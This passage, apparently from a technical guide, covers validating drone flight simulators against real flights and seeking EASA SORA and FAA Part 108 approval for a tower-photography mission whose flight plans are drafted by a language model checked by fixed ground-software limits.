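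Validation compares the simulation with real flights, and it has to cover the behaviour the operator wants to rely on. The two SaFUZZ failures that did not recur on a real drone show that simulated and real behaviour can differ. A simulator can reproduce a drone's track accurately but still model the geofence incorrectly. An operator who wants to use simulated geofence breaches as evidence should therefore trigger a few real ones over an empty field and compare how far past the boundary the drone travels in simulation and in flight.

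The range of use is the set of conditions in which the comparison holds. If the validation flights took place in winds of 1 to 5 m/s, a rehearsal in a 6 m/s wind is outside the range, even if the simulator runs it without errors. The range should also include the aircraft, firmware, payload and speeds.

Uncertainty is the size of the error that remains. Suppose the largest difference between simulated and real positions in ten field flights was 0.9 m. The operator may be tempted to treat 0.9 m as the maximum. If the flights are alike and independent, though, the next one has the same chance as any other of being the worst of the eleven, so the chance that it exceeds 0.9 m is 1 in 11, or about 9%. In general:

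chance that the next flight exceeds the largest error so far = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

Bringing this down to 5% takes 19 flights. The 20 clean field flights suggested for the staged release would be enough if someone recorded the true track each time.

Using flight tests to justify a simulation that then replaces flight tests is somewhat circular, but it allows many more cases to be tested. Twenty real flights can validate a simulator that then tests an emergency return from hundreds of places along the route, in every wind direction, which is more than anyone would fly for real. The real flights have to come first, because a simulator with no flight data behind it doesn't meet EASA's condition, however detailed its scenery.

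### Approval in the United States

American operators currently fly small drones under rules called Part 107 and need a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight. Aerospace America describes a nationwide waiver that lets Titan Protection and Consulting, a security company in Kansas, fly up to 50 feet (15 m) above the ground or the highest object on a property. The justification is that most other aircraft fly above 400 feet. Rehearsing a mission in simulation would add little to that argument, although it could show that a particular plan stays below the height limit.

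The FAA wants to replace these waivers with standard rules, called Part 108, and published its proposal on August 7, 2025. In January 2026, it reopened public comments on how drones and crewed aircraft detect and give way to each other, so those parts in particular may change. The final text had been under White House review since July 10 and was still unpublished on December 3, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

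Part 108 would separate the approvals much as the first table in this section does:

- **The operator and operation.** Lower-risk operators would need a permit, with limits on aircraft weight, fleet size and the population below. Higher-risk ones would need an operating certificate, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) says would involve a safety management system, more training and closer FAA oversight.
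- **The flight area.** The FAA would approve the boundaries, the take-off and landing zones and an estimate of daily flights, according to Ridlon, in *FAA Proposes New Rule to Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.
- **The aircraft.** FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* explains that drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would test them against standards agreed by the industry and declare that they comply.

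How much simulation counts towards the aircraft's approval would therefore depend largely on those industry standards. One existing standard, from ASTM (2020), relies on real flying and sets out how to plan the minimum flights needed to demonstrate a low-risk drone's reliability.

The proposed Part 108 rules are unusually favorable to automation. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) predicts mainly autonomous flights with little or no involvement from the person supervising, and quotes the FAA's view that individual pilot certificates should not be necessary. Flight coordinators would give high-level commands and would not steer. An operator who types "photograph the water tower" already works roughly this way.

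Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out manual control, as DLA Piper (2025) reported in October. The objection matters for watched flights because a pilot may need to take over in an emergency. When one of Chambers and colleagues' drones had a wrong altitude reading, the pilot saved it by taking manual control. An order to return would not have helped, since the drone was already on its way home. If coordinators can only order the drone to hold, return or land, a rehearsal has to show that at least one of those orders works in each emergency.

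A manufacturer's declaration covers the system that the manufacturer tested, and an operator who adds a language model afterwards may be flying a different system. It is probably safest to keep the model outside the approved aircraft, so that it can only submit plans to ground software with fixed limits.

The FAA also proposed relaxing the duty to detect and avoid other aircraft within 50 feet of structures, where drones would have the right of way. The tower photo points would qualify because they are 10 m from the wall. Most of the 1,500 m route would not, unless it followed other structures. There may also be more air traffic beside the tower than expected. VAI's *Part 108*, from a helicopter industry association, reports that a small sample of the association's members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures.

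### A file for the tower mission

A SORA application ends with a set of documents that EASA calls a comprehensive safety portfolio. It describes the operation and sets out the safety claims, the requirements that follow from them and the evidence for each. A table called a compliance matrix links every requirement to its evidence.

The description has to define three zones, and simulation can help size them. The drone normally stays in the flight geography. The contingency volume surrounds that zone and is where the crew or autopilot tries to bring the drone back. The ground risk buffer lies beyond the contingency volume and is where a drone that has gone out of control should come down.

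Suppose the tower drone crosses the edge of the flight geography at 10 m/s, takes one second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². It travels:

10 × 1 + 10² ÷ (2 × 3) = 27 m

Including 3 m for position error, the contingency volume has to extend at least 30 m. Simulating the breach in the strongest permitted wind would show whether the real autopilot software needs more than that. Under EASA's basic rule, the buffer is as wide as the greatest height of the volume inside it. If that height is 50 m, the operator has to count the people within 80 m (30 + 50) of the flight geography.

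EASA expects the crew or the drone's systems to start ending the flight as soon as the drone leaves the contingency volume. The operator therefore needs both an inner geofence that makes the drone hold or return and an outer boundary for ending the flight.

At SAIL II, the main entries might look like this:

| Claim | Simulation evidence | Flight evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every accepted plan stays in the flight geography | 300 random runs of each plan, with the closest approach to every boundary | 20 field flights with an independent record of the track | Position errors larger than those tested |
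| The drone responds safely to GNSS loss | Loss at each stage of the flight, in wind from each direction | GNSS loss over an empty field | Signals that reflect off the tower |
| The drone returns before the battery runs low | Headwind runs, with energy calculated from measured power | Power measurements and a return triggered in the air | Cold or worn batteries |
| The flight ends if the drone crosses the outer boundary | Breaches at full speed from several directions | Real breaches over an empty field | Failures that disable the autopilot itself |
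| The aircraft matches the approved configuration | None | Firmware, parameters and plan read back from the drone | Faults in parts that the read-back doesn't cover |

Most of these claims would need only a declaration or the medium level of proof, but the authority can ask for the evidence behind a declaration. The operator should also keep the failed runs and explain what changed after each one, because a reviewer who sees only passes can't tell whether the tests could have found a fault.

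The language model needs its own entry in the approval file. For SAIL II drones with novel or complex features, EASA asks the designer for a short written justification that a likely failure would cause little harm, with diagrams of how the system works. A model that writes flight plans could reasonably count as such a feature if it is part of the system. The justification is much easier to write if safety doesn't depend on the model being right. The designer can then assume that the model will sometimes produce a bad plan and show that the program checks, the rehearsal and the geofence stop it. The justification is also more likely to remain valid when the model is updated, because the evidence concerns the checks, which stay the same. If the model gives commands during the flight, the justification has to rely on the limits in the ground software and the autopilot, since no rehearsal has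 screened those commands.

The file does not cover damage to the tower, because SORA assesses risks to people. EASA leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment, preferably made with the organisation responsible for the structure. The photo points are 10 m from the tower's wall, so a drone could drift into it without leaving the approved volume. The 10 m limit is the operator's own rule. Before the first flight, the operator should agree it with the tower's owner and show the owner the clearance results from the rehearsals and the field flights.
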